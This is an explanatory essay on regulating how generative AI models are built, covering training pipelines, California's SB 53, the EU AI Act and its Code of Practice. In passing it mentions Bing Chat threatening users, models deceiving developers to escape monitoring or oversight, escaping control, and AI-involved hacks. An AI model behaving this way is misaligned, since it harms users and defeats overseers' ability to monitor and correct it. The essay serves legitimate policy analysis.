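# Can the development of generative AI models be regulated effectively?

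## How generative models are made and what regulating the process means

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images, audio, video or software code in response to a request. The best known are language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which people use through chat services and other companies' products. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, governments have proposed and passed many rules for these models. Some cover what a finished model may do, while others cover how a company builds, tests and documents it. Lawmakers, researchers and developers disagree about whether the second kind can work.

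### From raw data to a released model

Nobody writes a generative model's behaviour by hand. Its core is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them (the "weights") until the outputs improve. The whole sequence from collecting data to releasing a model is the training pipeline. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, its stages often overlap and repeat, and different companies sometimes carry them out. Job titles and paperwork vary, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

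| Stage | Main decision | Who usually decides | Usual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and filtering | What goes in, and what the filters remove | Data and legal teams | Internal dataset records; a general public description |
| Pre-training | Model size and computing budget | Research leads and executives | Internal logs and saved versions of the model |
| Post-training | Which behaviour to reward | Research and policy teams | Instructions to raters; sometimes a published statement of intended behaviour |
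| Internal testing | Which risks to test, and which results are acceptable | Safety teams, sometimes with outside testers | Test results, with a summary in the system card |
| Internal use | Which staff may use the model, and for what | Company leadership | Internal logs, often nothing public |
| Release | Who gets access, and with what safeguards | Company leadership, on safety teams' advice | System card and usage policy |
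| Updates after release | Whether a change needs fresh tests | Product and safety teams | Release notes; sometimes a new safety report |

Training data come from the open web, licensing deals, users and paid trainers. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) lists all of these sources. Engineers then filter out duplicates, some personal information and harmful content, and sometimes text that would teach dangerous skills. Outsiders can see little of this. Commercial developers who met with the US Government Accountability Office for a 2024 report disclosed no details about their datasets, and the office concluded that it could not judge whether their curation worked. The EU's AI Act has since added a public record for this stage, such as Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5.

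Pre-training is the first and largest training stage. The model works through billions or trillions of examples and learns to predict missing pieces, such as a word blanked out of a sentence. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the company has to commit much of that before anyone can test the result.

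Pre-training produces a "base model" with broad knowledge, which post-training then shapes into a usable product. Developers give the model worked examples to imitate and reward answers that human raters prefer or that a program can verify, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. They alternate these steps with tests until the model meets their specification. Much of what a regulator would care about, including which requests the model refuses, depends on these choices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains in ability increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pre-training. A rule that covered only pre-training would miss much of this recent progress.

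Internal testing combines benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, with "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The developer then judges the results and usually explains its judgement in a system card, its published report on a model's training, tests, risks and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treats the model as having abilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones, and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards it had applied to two earlier models. Outsiders sometimes take part. METR, an independent evaluator, tested an earlier Anthropic model for its ability to speed up AI research, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes METR's findings as consistent with the company's own assessment. Anthropic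 still drew up the risk policy, weighed the results and wrote the report.

A developer's staff may use a model in their work before its public release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's engineers used the two models during prerelease testing to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Duties that begin only at release would not cover this use.

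A developer can release a model by publishing its weights for anyone to download (an "open-weight" release) or by keeping them on its own servers and letting customers send requests. It can also give different users different access to the same model. Anthropic, for example, offers one underlying model as Fable, which is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos, which is available to organisations that apply and pass a verification programme.

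Developers keep changing models after that by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on selected data, and by connecting them to current information. OpenAI published a separate safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an October update to two models. It covers training data, attempts to bypass safeguards, and false statements. A downstream developer, meaning a company or person that adapts another developer's model or builds a product on it, can also fine-tune a model without knowing how the original developer made it. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that the original developer may not know how or why others will fine-tune its model. A law that places duties on "the developer" therefore has to specify which company it means and how large a change makes a new model.

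### Rules on process, substance and outcomes

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defines substantive regulation as limits on what developers can do with their AI systems, and process regulation as limits on how they do it. It uses food law as an example. A ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, because it limits what a producer may sell. A duty to print nutrition facts is process regulation, because the producer can keep the same recipe but has to work out what is in the food and disclose it. The example can be extended to outcome regulation, which would be the law that lets a poisoned customer claim compensation, whatever procedures the kitchen followed.

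The same division applies to AI. The AI Act's ban on certain uses, such as social scoring by governments, is a substantive rule. A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities and report the results is a process rule. Liability for harm when someone acts on a chatbot's bad advice would be outcome regulation.

Process rules vary widely, and a scheme in *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) helps to separate them. It sorts rules by the point at which they intervene in a firm's work. Technology-based rules intervene while the firm is acting and prescribe equipment or steps. Performance-based rules specify a result that the firm must achieve or avoid and leave the method open. Management-based rules intervene at the planning stage and require the firm to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them.

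American meat and poultry plants came under a management-based rule in 1996. Each plant identifies the hazards at every stage of processing, picks the points where it can control them, sets a limit for each point, monitors it, and keeps records that federal inspectors may examine. The government does not approve the plan in advance but can later find it inadequate. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals is much looser. Firms must write a plan for using less of them, but they do not have to carry it out, and the public never sees it. Both count as management-based regulation, so laws of this type can differ greatly in how much they require of firms.

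Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, bring this way of thinking to AI. One of their examples, Article 10 of the AI Act, contains a standard for the statistical properties of the data that developers of certain AI tools may use in training. That is a technology-based rule, since it prescribes how to build. Article 9 is management-based. For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, it calls for risk management as a "continuous iterative process" across the system's whole life, including foreseeable misuse and risks that emerge after sale. For a performance-based rule, Coglianese and Crum turn to cars: an AI-assisted braking system can reasonably face the same test as any other brakes. (A duty to run such a test would be a process rule. The performance standard is the duty to pass it.)

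Disclosure duties are harder to classify under this scheme. When a label is meant to inform shoppers, providing information is the goal, and the regulator still has to choose how to achieve it. Coglianese and Lazer count a label as an elementary management-based rule if its purpose is to make managers notice their own figures and change what they do. A system card could serve either purpose.

They argue that the kind of rule that suits an industry depends mainly on how cheaply the government can measure the results it cares about and how similar and stable the industry's firms are. Performance standards work well where measurement is cheap, and the government can prescribe a technology where firms are alike and stable. The case for management-based regulation is strongest where neither condition holds, because the firms then know far more than the regulator about how to control the risk.

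Coglianese and Crum place AI in that last situation. This seems right for AI as a whole, but it is less obvious for the handful of companies that train the most capable models, since most of those models use the same basic network design, the transformer. For these companies, the better reason is probably change over time, given how far the source of progress has shifted from pre-training to later stages. But Coglianese and Lazer call the benefits of flexibility "just potential" until the regulator can make firms include the public's goals in their plans and then act on those plans.

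### Why purpose is a poor handle on a general-purpose model

A credit-scoring model is built only to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan. Its developer trains it on some past loans with recorded outcomes and tests its predictions on the rest. A regulator with the same data can repeat the test and compare error rates across groups of applicants. Wang and colleagues explain that evaluation works comparatively well here because the target is obvious, the range of inputs is limited, and other evaluators can reproduce the result. The risks also resemble those of models for hiring or tenant screening, so one set of rules on discrimination, notice and explanation can cover all of these models.

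A general-purpose AI model, in the AI Act's terms, can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The same model might write children's stories, which could include unsuitable material, draft legal documents, which could contain invented facts or expose a client's secrets, or write code, which could have security holes. These uses share no single purpose. Benchmarks of general ability are often only weakly related to performance on any one of them, and each customer's instructions and fine-tuning change the model's behaviour further. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a rule could still require something narrow, such as that a chatbot answer a request for self-harm instructions with information about a crisis hotline, but no list of such rules would cover everything the model can do.

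The EU ran into this problem while writing the AI Act. The Act sorts AI systems by intended use into four levels of risk, from unacceptable to minimal. During the negotiations, lawmakers added separate provisions for general-purpose models, which moved the focus from particular uses to the technology itself, according to Stanford's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024), a survey of AI laws and proposals worldwide.

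A law that cannot sort models by purpose needs another way to determine which ones it covers. Legislators have often used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. A threshold is easy to define and measure but can be a poor proxy for harm, so Casper and colleagues defend it most readily for light procedural duties, where a mistake means a little unnecessary paperwork for some company.

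### What would count as success

Coglianese and Lazer judge a rule's effectiveness by its impact on the social goal it serves, not by whether its benefits exceed its costs. A stricter test makes sense for AI. Here, a process rule is effective if developers comply with it, compliance changes what they do, and the change reduces harm at a reasonable cost. A company could file an excellent risk assessment and then release the same model it would have released anyway. It could also overhaul its testing and catch nothing that would have hurt anyone. Evidence is scarcer for each successive condition, because an inspector can quickly establish that a document exists, but nobody observes an accident that better testing prevented.

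Three obstacles recur in debates about such rules. Training pipelines are opaque, and most of the expertise needed to understand them is inside the companies that build them. Developers have conflicting incentives, since the firm that must look for reasons to delay a model also earns money by releasing it. And when harm occurs, users are closer to the model than its developer is, because they choose what to ask and what to do with the answer. The proposed remedies are documentation; audits, in which someone outside the development team checks whether a developer's claims are accurate or its conduct meets a rule or standard; and process standards, which specify what competent testing and risk management involve.

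People who agree on that much still divide into roughly four camps. The first wants developers to publish their own safety plans and be legally bound to follow them. This position draws support from Casper and colleagues' argument that thin evidence about AI risk is a reason to adopt process rules now. The second wants the state to set developers' duties and inspect whether they fulfil them. The third is stricter and wants detailed standards or official approval in place before any release. The fourth, which includes Wang and colleagues, would regulate the uses of these models and the harms they cause instead of their development.

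## The view that developers should publish safety plans and be held to them

Supporters of this view point out that AI companies know more about their models than any government does, and that a statute prescribing how to build or test a model might be out of date within a year. They would rather have each company write down how it will handle severe risks, publish the plan and face penalties for breaking it. The plans and reports would also give lawmakers information they now lack, which they could use to write stricter rules later or to decide that none are needed. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts this approach into law.

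### Thin evidence as a reason to act

Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and called for rules based on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues think the rules should come before the evidence. Much of the evidence a lawmaker would want is inside the companies, which choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published an account of the decisions that led to it. Outside research has gaps too, because some harms are much easier to measure than others. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

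Waiting does little to fill these gaps, because companies rarely gain from releasing bad news about their own products. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation.

The argument depends on the difference between substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing certain models, and process rules, such as a duty to test models and report the results. Not knowing the risks can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, because a mistaken ban would deprive people of something useful. It is a poor reason to delay a process rule, because if a model turns out to be harmless, the company has only done some unnecessary paperwork, whereas the government finds out sooner if it is dangerous. So the less anyone knows about the risks, the stronger the case for process rules. This is persuasive, but only if the reports contain something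 the government could not easily have learned otherwise, since a vague report costs money to produce and nobody learns anything from it.

Casper and colleagues list 15 policy goals, nine of which would require developers to produce documents. Developers would register their most capable models with the government, describe each model's intended behaviour and scale, assess its risks, have an independent party assess them too, and write a plan for reducing them. They would also report on how people use the model after release, and document their security, their computing resources and any procedure for shutting a model down. Four more goals cover access to information for the public and the authorities, courts' power to compare one developer's documents with another's, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports. The last two are a government institute for AI research and labels on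 AI-generated content. In February 2025 they credited the EU with meeting nine of the 15 goals in full and the United States, at federal level, with one. None of the seven jurisdictions they compared had given courts the power to compare developers' documents.

That missing power matters because Casper and colleagues expect documentation to change companies' behaviour through the courts. Without a legal duty to document risks, a company has reason not to write its worries down. Lawyers warn engineers that an email about a design flaw may reach an opposing attorney, and Ford lost *Grimshaw v. Ford* partly because of its internal communications. A firm that investigates a danger can therefore be worse off in court than one that never looked. A duty to document takes away the option of not looking. If someone is later harmed, a court can demand the risk assessment, which may show that the company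 knew about the danger and went ahead, or that its assessment was much weaker than its competitors'. Managers who expect this have a reason to do the assessment properly and act on it before release. Casper and colleagues call this the "7D effect", after a deliberately overlong phrase about the discoverable documentation of dangerous deeds.

Lawyers can adapt to a documentation duty too, by removing most of the substance from an assessment or steering the company towards tests that are unlikely to reveal problems. The best remedy is to compare developers' assessments, since a thin one looks worse beside a thorough one, but this fails if the whole industry writes thin assessments.

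Casper and colleagues answer the objection that 15 duties would overburden developers by arguing that process rules cost far less than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised the most demanding steps, such as risk assessments and staged releases. This is convincing for those three companies but less so for a new entrant with a small legal team. The existing promises also weaken the case for the law a little, because a rule that requires what companies already do will not change much at first. Its value would come later, when it would stop companies from quietly dropping promises that had become inconvenient.

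The other objection is that reporting duties are a slippery slope to heavier regulation and lawsuits. Casper and colleagues accept that this happens, but say that any further rules would follow because the new information had persuaded policymakers, as evidence should. This is a fair answer to someone who fears mistaken regulation, but it will reassure a company that fears liability less, since courts' comparison of documents is supposed to increase liability. Legislators also respond to headlines as well as to evidence. Less than fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53, a press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight". That looks like a step toward heavier regulation, though it followed a year of alarming incidents and may owe more to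 them than to the reporting duties.

### What SB 53 requires

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended an approach they called "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 53 followed a few months later. According to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the new law left out some of the earlier bill's most disputed provisions, including a duty to be able to shut a model down completely. SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties and other critical harms, whereas SB 53 mentions "due care" only in its opening statement of the legislature's intentions.

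The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The usefulness of this measure is disputed. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Large frontier developers have the heavier duties.

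The plans concern only "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model would have to contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The law doesn't cover discrimination, bad medical advice or most fraud, however many people they affect in total.

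The law requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, called a frontier AI framework. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those decisions and safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance, relevant industry standards, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight.

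The law does not set an acceptable level of risk or specify which tests a model has to pass, so each company decides for itself. Suppose one developer commits in its framework to an outside test for biological risks before every major release. If it skips the test, it breaks California law, even though the statute does not mention such a test. A rival that commits only to an internal review can legally stop there. Cautious lawyers may therefore prefer modest commitments. A company can also change its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could weaken a commitment and then comply with the weaker one, though it would get some bad publicity.

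SB 53 is stricter than the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals because it requires developers to publish their plans and carry them out. It is looser than the rule for meat plants because it does not provide for inspectors.

The main duties are as follows:

| Duty | Who owes it | Timing | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review every year; publish important changes within 30 days | The public |
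| Transparency report | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially changed model | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
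| Warning of imminent danger to life | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovery | Police or another suitable authority |

Smaller frontier developers have to include only basic product information in the transparency report: the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their framework. An ordinary system card can serve as the report. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The retained copy could matter a good deal in court, where the 7D effect is supposed to operate.

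The reports on internal use address a gap in many older proposals, which applied only once a model reached the public. These reports and incident reports are confidential, and the law exempts both from public-records requests. The public will get an anonymised yearly summary of incidents, starting in 2027.

California's law defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An AI system that broke into another company's computers without doing any of these things would not qualify. In September 2026, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that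 the law had not covered a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, called that a mistake.

Whistleblower protections are meant to help employees expose what the reports miss. A frontier developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who tells the authorities or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. These protections are strong, but they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who discover a problem have to rely on California's general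 whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties for breaches of the safety duties, up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. That is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company in the upper tier. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that ignores its reporting duties faces no fine under it.

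### The first year

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that "trust but verify" does not include enough verification. In ARI's view, the state has no systematic way to check compliance, and enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. According to the legislative analysis in the California Assembly's *SB 53*, an earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits of companies' compliance with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 so that an auditing industry had time to grow. The final law only requires companies to explain how they use third parties.

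Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law. They describe SB 53 as a way to avoid both the risk of locking in bad policy by writing rules too early and the risk of leaving people exposed by writing them too late. In their account, companies design the safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. On the text alone, ARI's view seems more accurate, because the act lets agencies receive reports and the Attorney General sue but gives nobody a new power to inspect a developer. Singer and colleagues themselves want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

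They treat several basic choices as still open in November 2026:

- **Which companies the law should cover.** The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.
- **How detailed a safety framework has to be.** If a general description is enough, there may be little in it for a company to violate.
- **How to sort incident reports.** Officials have to work out which ones need urgent attention.

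Singer and colleagues also want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents and California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make its abilities grow very quickly. Three people who worked on their report have since joined organizations it concerns. One writer went to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, to OpenAI.

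It is too early to say whether SB 53 has changed how companies behave, because the first official summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027. For now, the most visible tests of developers' conduct are disputes. These include the disagreement over whether OpenAI followed its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and the lawsuit announced in the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which accuses OpenAI of endangering the public.

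### Other states and Congress

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the core of all three states' laws. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is stricter than California's law in at least two respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, and it creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to undergo audits by independent third parties, which California's does not. Singer and colleagues say that SB 53 inspired both laws, but this is only partly right for New York, whose legislature had passed a version of RAISE before Newsom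 signed SB 53. Colorado's act is a different kind of law. The law firm O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) explains that it concerns discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, and that it covers businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it.

A federal law could override the state laws, which is called preemption, and SB 53 does not apply where it is preempted. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed such a law, so the state laws remain in force. The Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in July 2025. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

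More recent proposals would replace state duties with federal ones. A House draft of June 2026 would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while barring states for three years from laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In July two of the House members most involved, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, backed a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would set uniform national standards, tiered by developer size, and includes the independent audits that California dropped, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A Senate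 draft goes further and would impose a duty of care and let the government stop a release, while also overriding state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

People who favour published plans could support or oppose preemption, depending on what would replace state law. The House draft and the FRONTIER Act would apply something like California's model nationwide. The Senate draft would replace that model with a much stronger role for government. A bare moratorium, like the one proposed in 2025, would have put nothing in its place.

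### Regulating the company and not each model

All of these laws must specify which developers they cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that coverage should depend on the size of a company's AI effort rather than on the properties of any one model or how someone uses it. Their sample wording would cover any company spending more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. By their count, only five to ten American firms produce the most advanced systems.

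Supporters of this view argue mainly that many risks do not belong to a single model. A company might fail to protect a powerful training method from theft by a foreign government, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee that was supposed to prevent such things. Models can also be dangerous in combination. For example, a highly capable autonomous agent might know nothing dangerous about biology, while a much weaker model does. Under a rule that assessed each model separately, both could pass, even though the company might connect them.

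Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. American law regulates many banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. Drug law can reasonably examine one product at a time, since a drug maker's later actions do not usually make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory. AI developers are more like banks than drug makers because they keep updating, connecting and monitoring their models after release.

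Ball and Ramakrishnan see a different weakness in rules on use. A tendency to deceive people, for instance, may develop in training, where users cannot see or correct it. Such rules can also apply far too broadly. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered in early 2025, would have required risk plans for AI that materially affected access to jobs and services. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it might have covered a small firm that merely advertised a vacancy on social media.

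They also see a problem with basing regulation on dangerous abilities themselves, since a developer could stay outside the law by not testing for them. Casper and colleagues find that liability law creates the same incentive not to look for dangers. A spending threshold avoids this incentive because the company's duties begin before anyone knows what its models can do.

SB 53 uses a model's training computation to decide who is a frontier developer, but many of its duties already concern the organisation, including its governance, security and internal use of models. Its use of revenue to define the upper tier is odd, though, because a start-up that raised billions of dollars and trained a leading model, but sold little, would not have to publish a safety framework. A test based on spending would cover that start-up. Neither test would cover a company that found a way to build a dangerous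 model cheaply, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would become less effective than the revenue test if research made training much less expensive.

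## The view that the state should set process duties and inspect compliance

SB 53 lets each company choose its own commitments and gives no official a new power to check whether it keeps them. Supporters of a stronger approach agree that developers know more about their models than governments do. They therefore think a company's safety plan must be backed by duties the company did not choose and by a regulator that can demand evidence and order changes. The EU's AI Act provides both. Its duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

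### Broad principles first, detailed rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to write a safety duty. Legislators can state a principle, such as that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, or a specific rule, such as that developers must test for dangerous abilities under a named protocol. Most duties fall somewhere in between. Specific rules are easier to enforce and make clear to companies what they must do, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer and suit cases where nobody yet knows which conduct works best.

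Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin with broad principles and make the duties more specific as good practice emerges. Meanwhile, regulators and independent third parties would closely watch how developers apply the principles, and governments would urgently build up their own expertise. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Outside evaluators would test models for dangerous abilities and check whether companies had followed their own policies.

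The recommendations depend on seven assumptions, which Schuett and colleagues list:

- The risks are poorly understood and changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Frontier developers are in the best position to improve those practices.
- Their incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
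- Frontier developers are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty.

Most of these are reasons for flexibility. The assumption about incentives is the reason for having an inspector, but it does not settle how specific the duties should be, as Schuett and colleagues admit. A company that puts profit before safety might interpret a principle in its own favour, or follow the wording of a rule and ignore its purpose.

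This view depends most on the claim that judging compliance is easier than writing rules. The claim is plausible for obvious failures, since an official who could not design a biological-risk test can still notice that a company never ran one. But deciding whether a test was hard enough to reveal what a model can do takes much of the knowledge needed to design it. If the regulator lacks that knowledge, the company's lawyers end up deciding what a broad principle requires.

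How detailed a rule should be also depends on the duty. Schuett and colleagues think regulators can already list the information developers should report, but they would keep duties to prevent misuse more abstract because the techniques are changing. For several years, developers mainly used human feedback to train models to refuse harmful requests. Then new research suggested that altering a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A rule that required human feedback would have tied companies to the older method.

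Schuett and colleagues would prefer detailed rules from the start if good safety measures already existed and officials could put them into words, if people outside the companies could innovate about as well as those inside, and if legal certainty were a main goal. In 2024 they did not think these conditions held. American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules written by the government's own experts and later moved towards principles, the reverse of the order they propose for AI. Their proposal therefore rests on a judgement about who has the expertise now, which could change.

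### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models by capability, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Training computation serves as a rough measure of capability. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its developer has further duties.

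That higher threshold is a tenth of California's, and there is no revenue test, so the heavier duties also cover a start-up with a leading model but few sales. Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, even if the developer plans to contest the presumption.

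| Duty | Article | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request | 53 | All general-purpose models, except open-source models without systemic risk |
| Give downstream developers the information they need | 53 | As above |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | 53 | All general-purpose models |
| Publish a summary of the training data | 53 | All general-purpose models |
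| Evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing | 55 | Models with systemic risk |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | 55 | Models with systemic risk |
| Track and report serious incidents | 55 | Models with systemic risk |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | 55 | Models with systemic risk |

Article 53 is mostly about information. Article 55 is much closer to what Schuett and colleagues call a principle, because it requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks without setting a maximum level of risk or prescribing a particular test.

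Systemic risk is also broader than California's catastrophic risk, because it has no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives as examples incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, cyberattacks, models that escape human control, manipulation of people, and threats to fundamental rights. The last two could include harms that build up across many people without a single disaster.

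### From risk identification to model report

Article 55 alone gives a developer little idea how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, supplies the detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models (roughly, the companies that develop the models and put them on the market), while the third chapter, Safety and Security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and European technical standards should eventually take over the Code's role.

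A company planning a model that it expects to cross the 10^25 threshold must settle its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. In the framework, the company explains how it will assess risks, what level of risk it will accept and who is responsible. It then gives an almost entirely unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

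The company next identifies the risks it must study. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks its model might pose, including risks to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm might occur. A scenario for biological weapons could describe a person with little training who uses the model's instructions to produce a known pathogen.

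To assess how realistic the scenario is, the company studies published research and past incidents, runs its own evaluations, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Its testers must try hard to bring out the model's full abilities, because a superficial test can make a dangerous model look safe. The Code also calls for independent external evaluators, with some exceptions.

The company compares the results with risk tiers it defined in advance by measurable abilities, leaving a margin for error. If the model gives a novice substantial help with the pathogen, the company might remove some biology papers from the training data, train the model to refuse such requests, or offer the full model only to vetted laboratories. It also has to protect the weights from theft, including by its own staff. It then reassesses the risk and must not go ahead if the risk is still unacceptable.

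The company puts all of this into a model report, which resembles a safety case. The report has to justify the decision to proceed and say what conditions would invalidate that justification. The company should get the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If it is acting in good faith, it may send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. After release, the company monitors the model and updates the report when its reasoning no longer holds. It also reports serious incidents, and has five days to do so for a serious cybersecurity breach.

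This is management-based regulation with an inspector, much like the American rule for meat plants. The company still chooses its own risk tiers, and the AI Office does not have to approve them before release. But the company's plan must cover the four compulsory risks, even if they are awkward for it, and the Office sees the reasoning as well as the conclusion. A company could satisfy California's SB 53 with a general promise to conduct an internal review, whereas a signatory in Europe would have to explain why that review was good enough.

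### How officials interpret a duty to organise well

The Code's eighth commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for risk, illustrates how hard it can be to write and enforce a process duty. Measure 8.1 requires companies to define and assign four responsibilities:

| Responsibility | Task | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board |
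| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | The head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Help the risk owners and check their work | A chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate | The head of internal audit |

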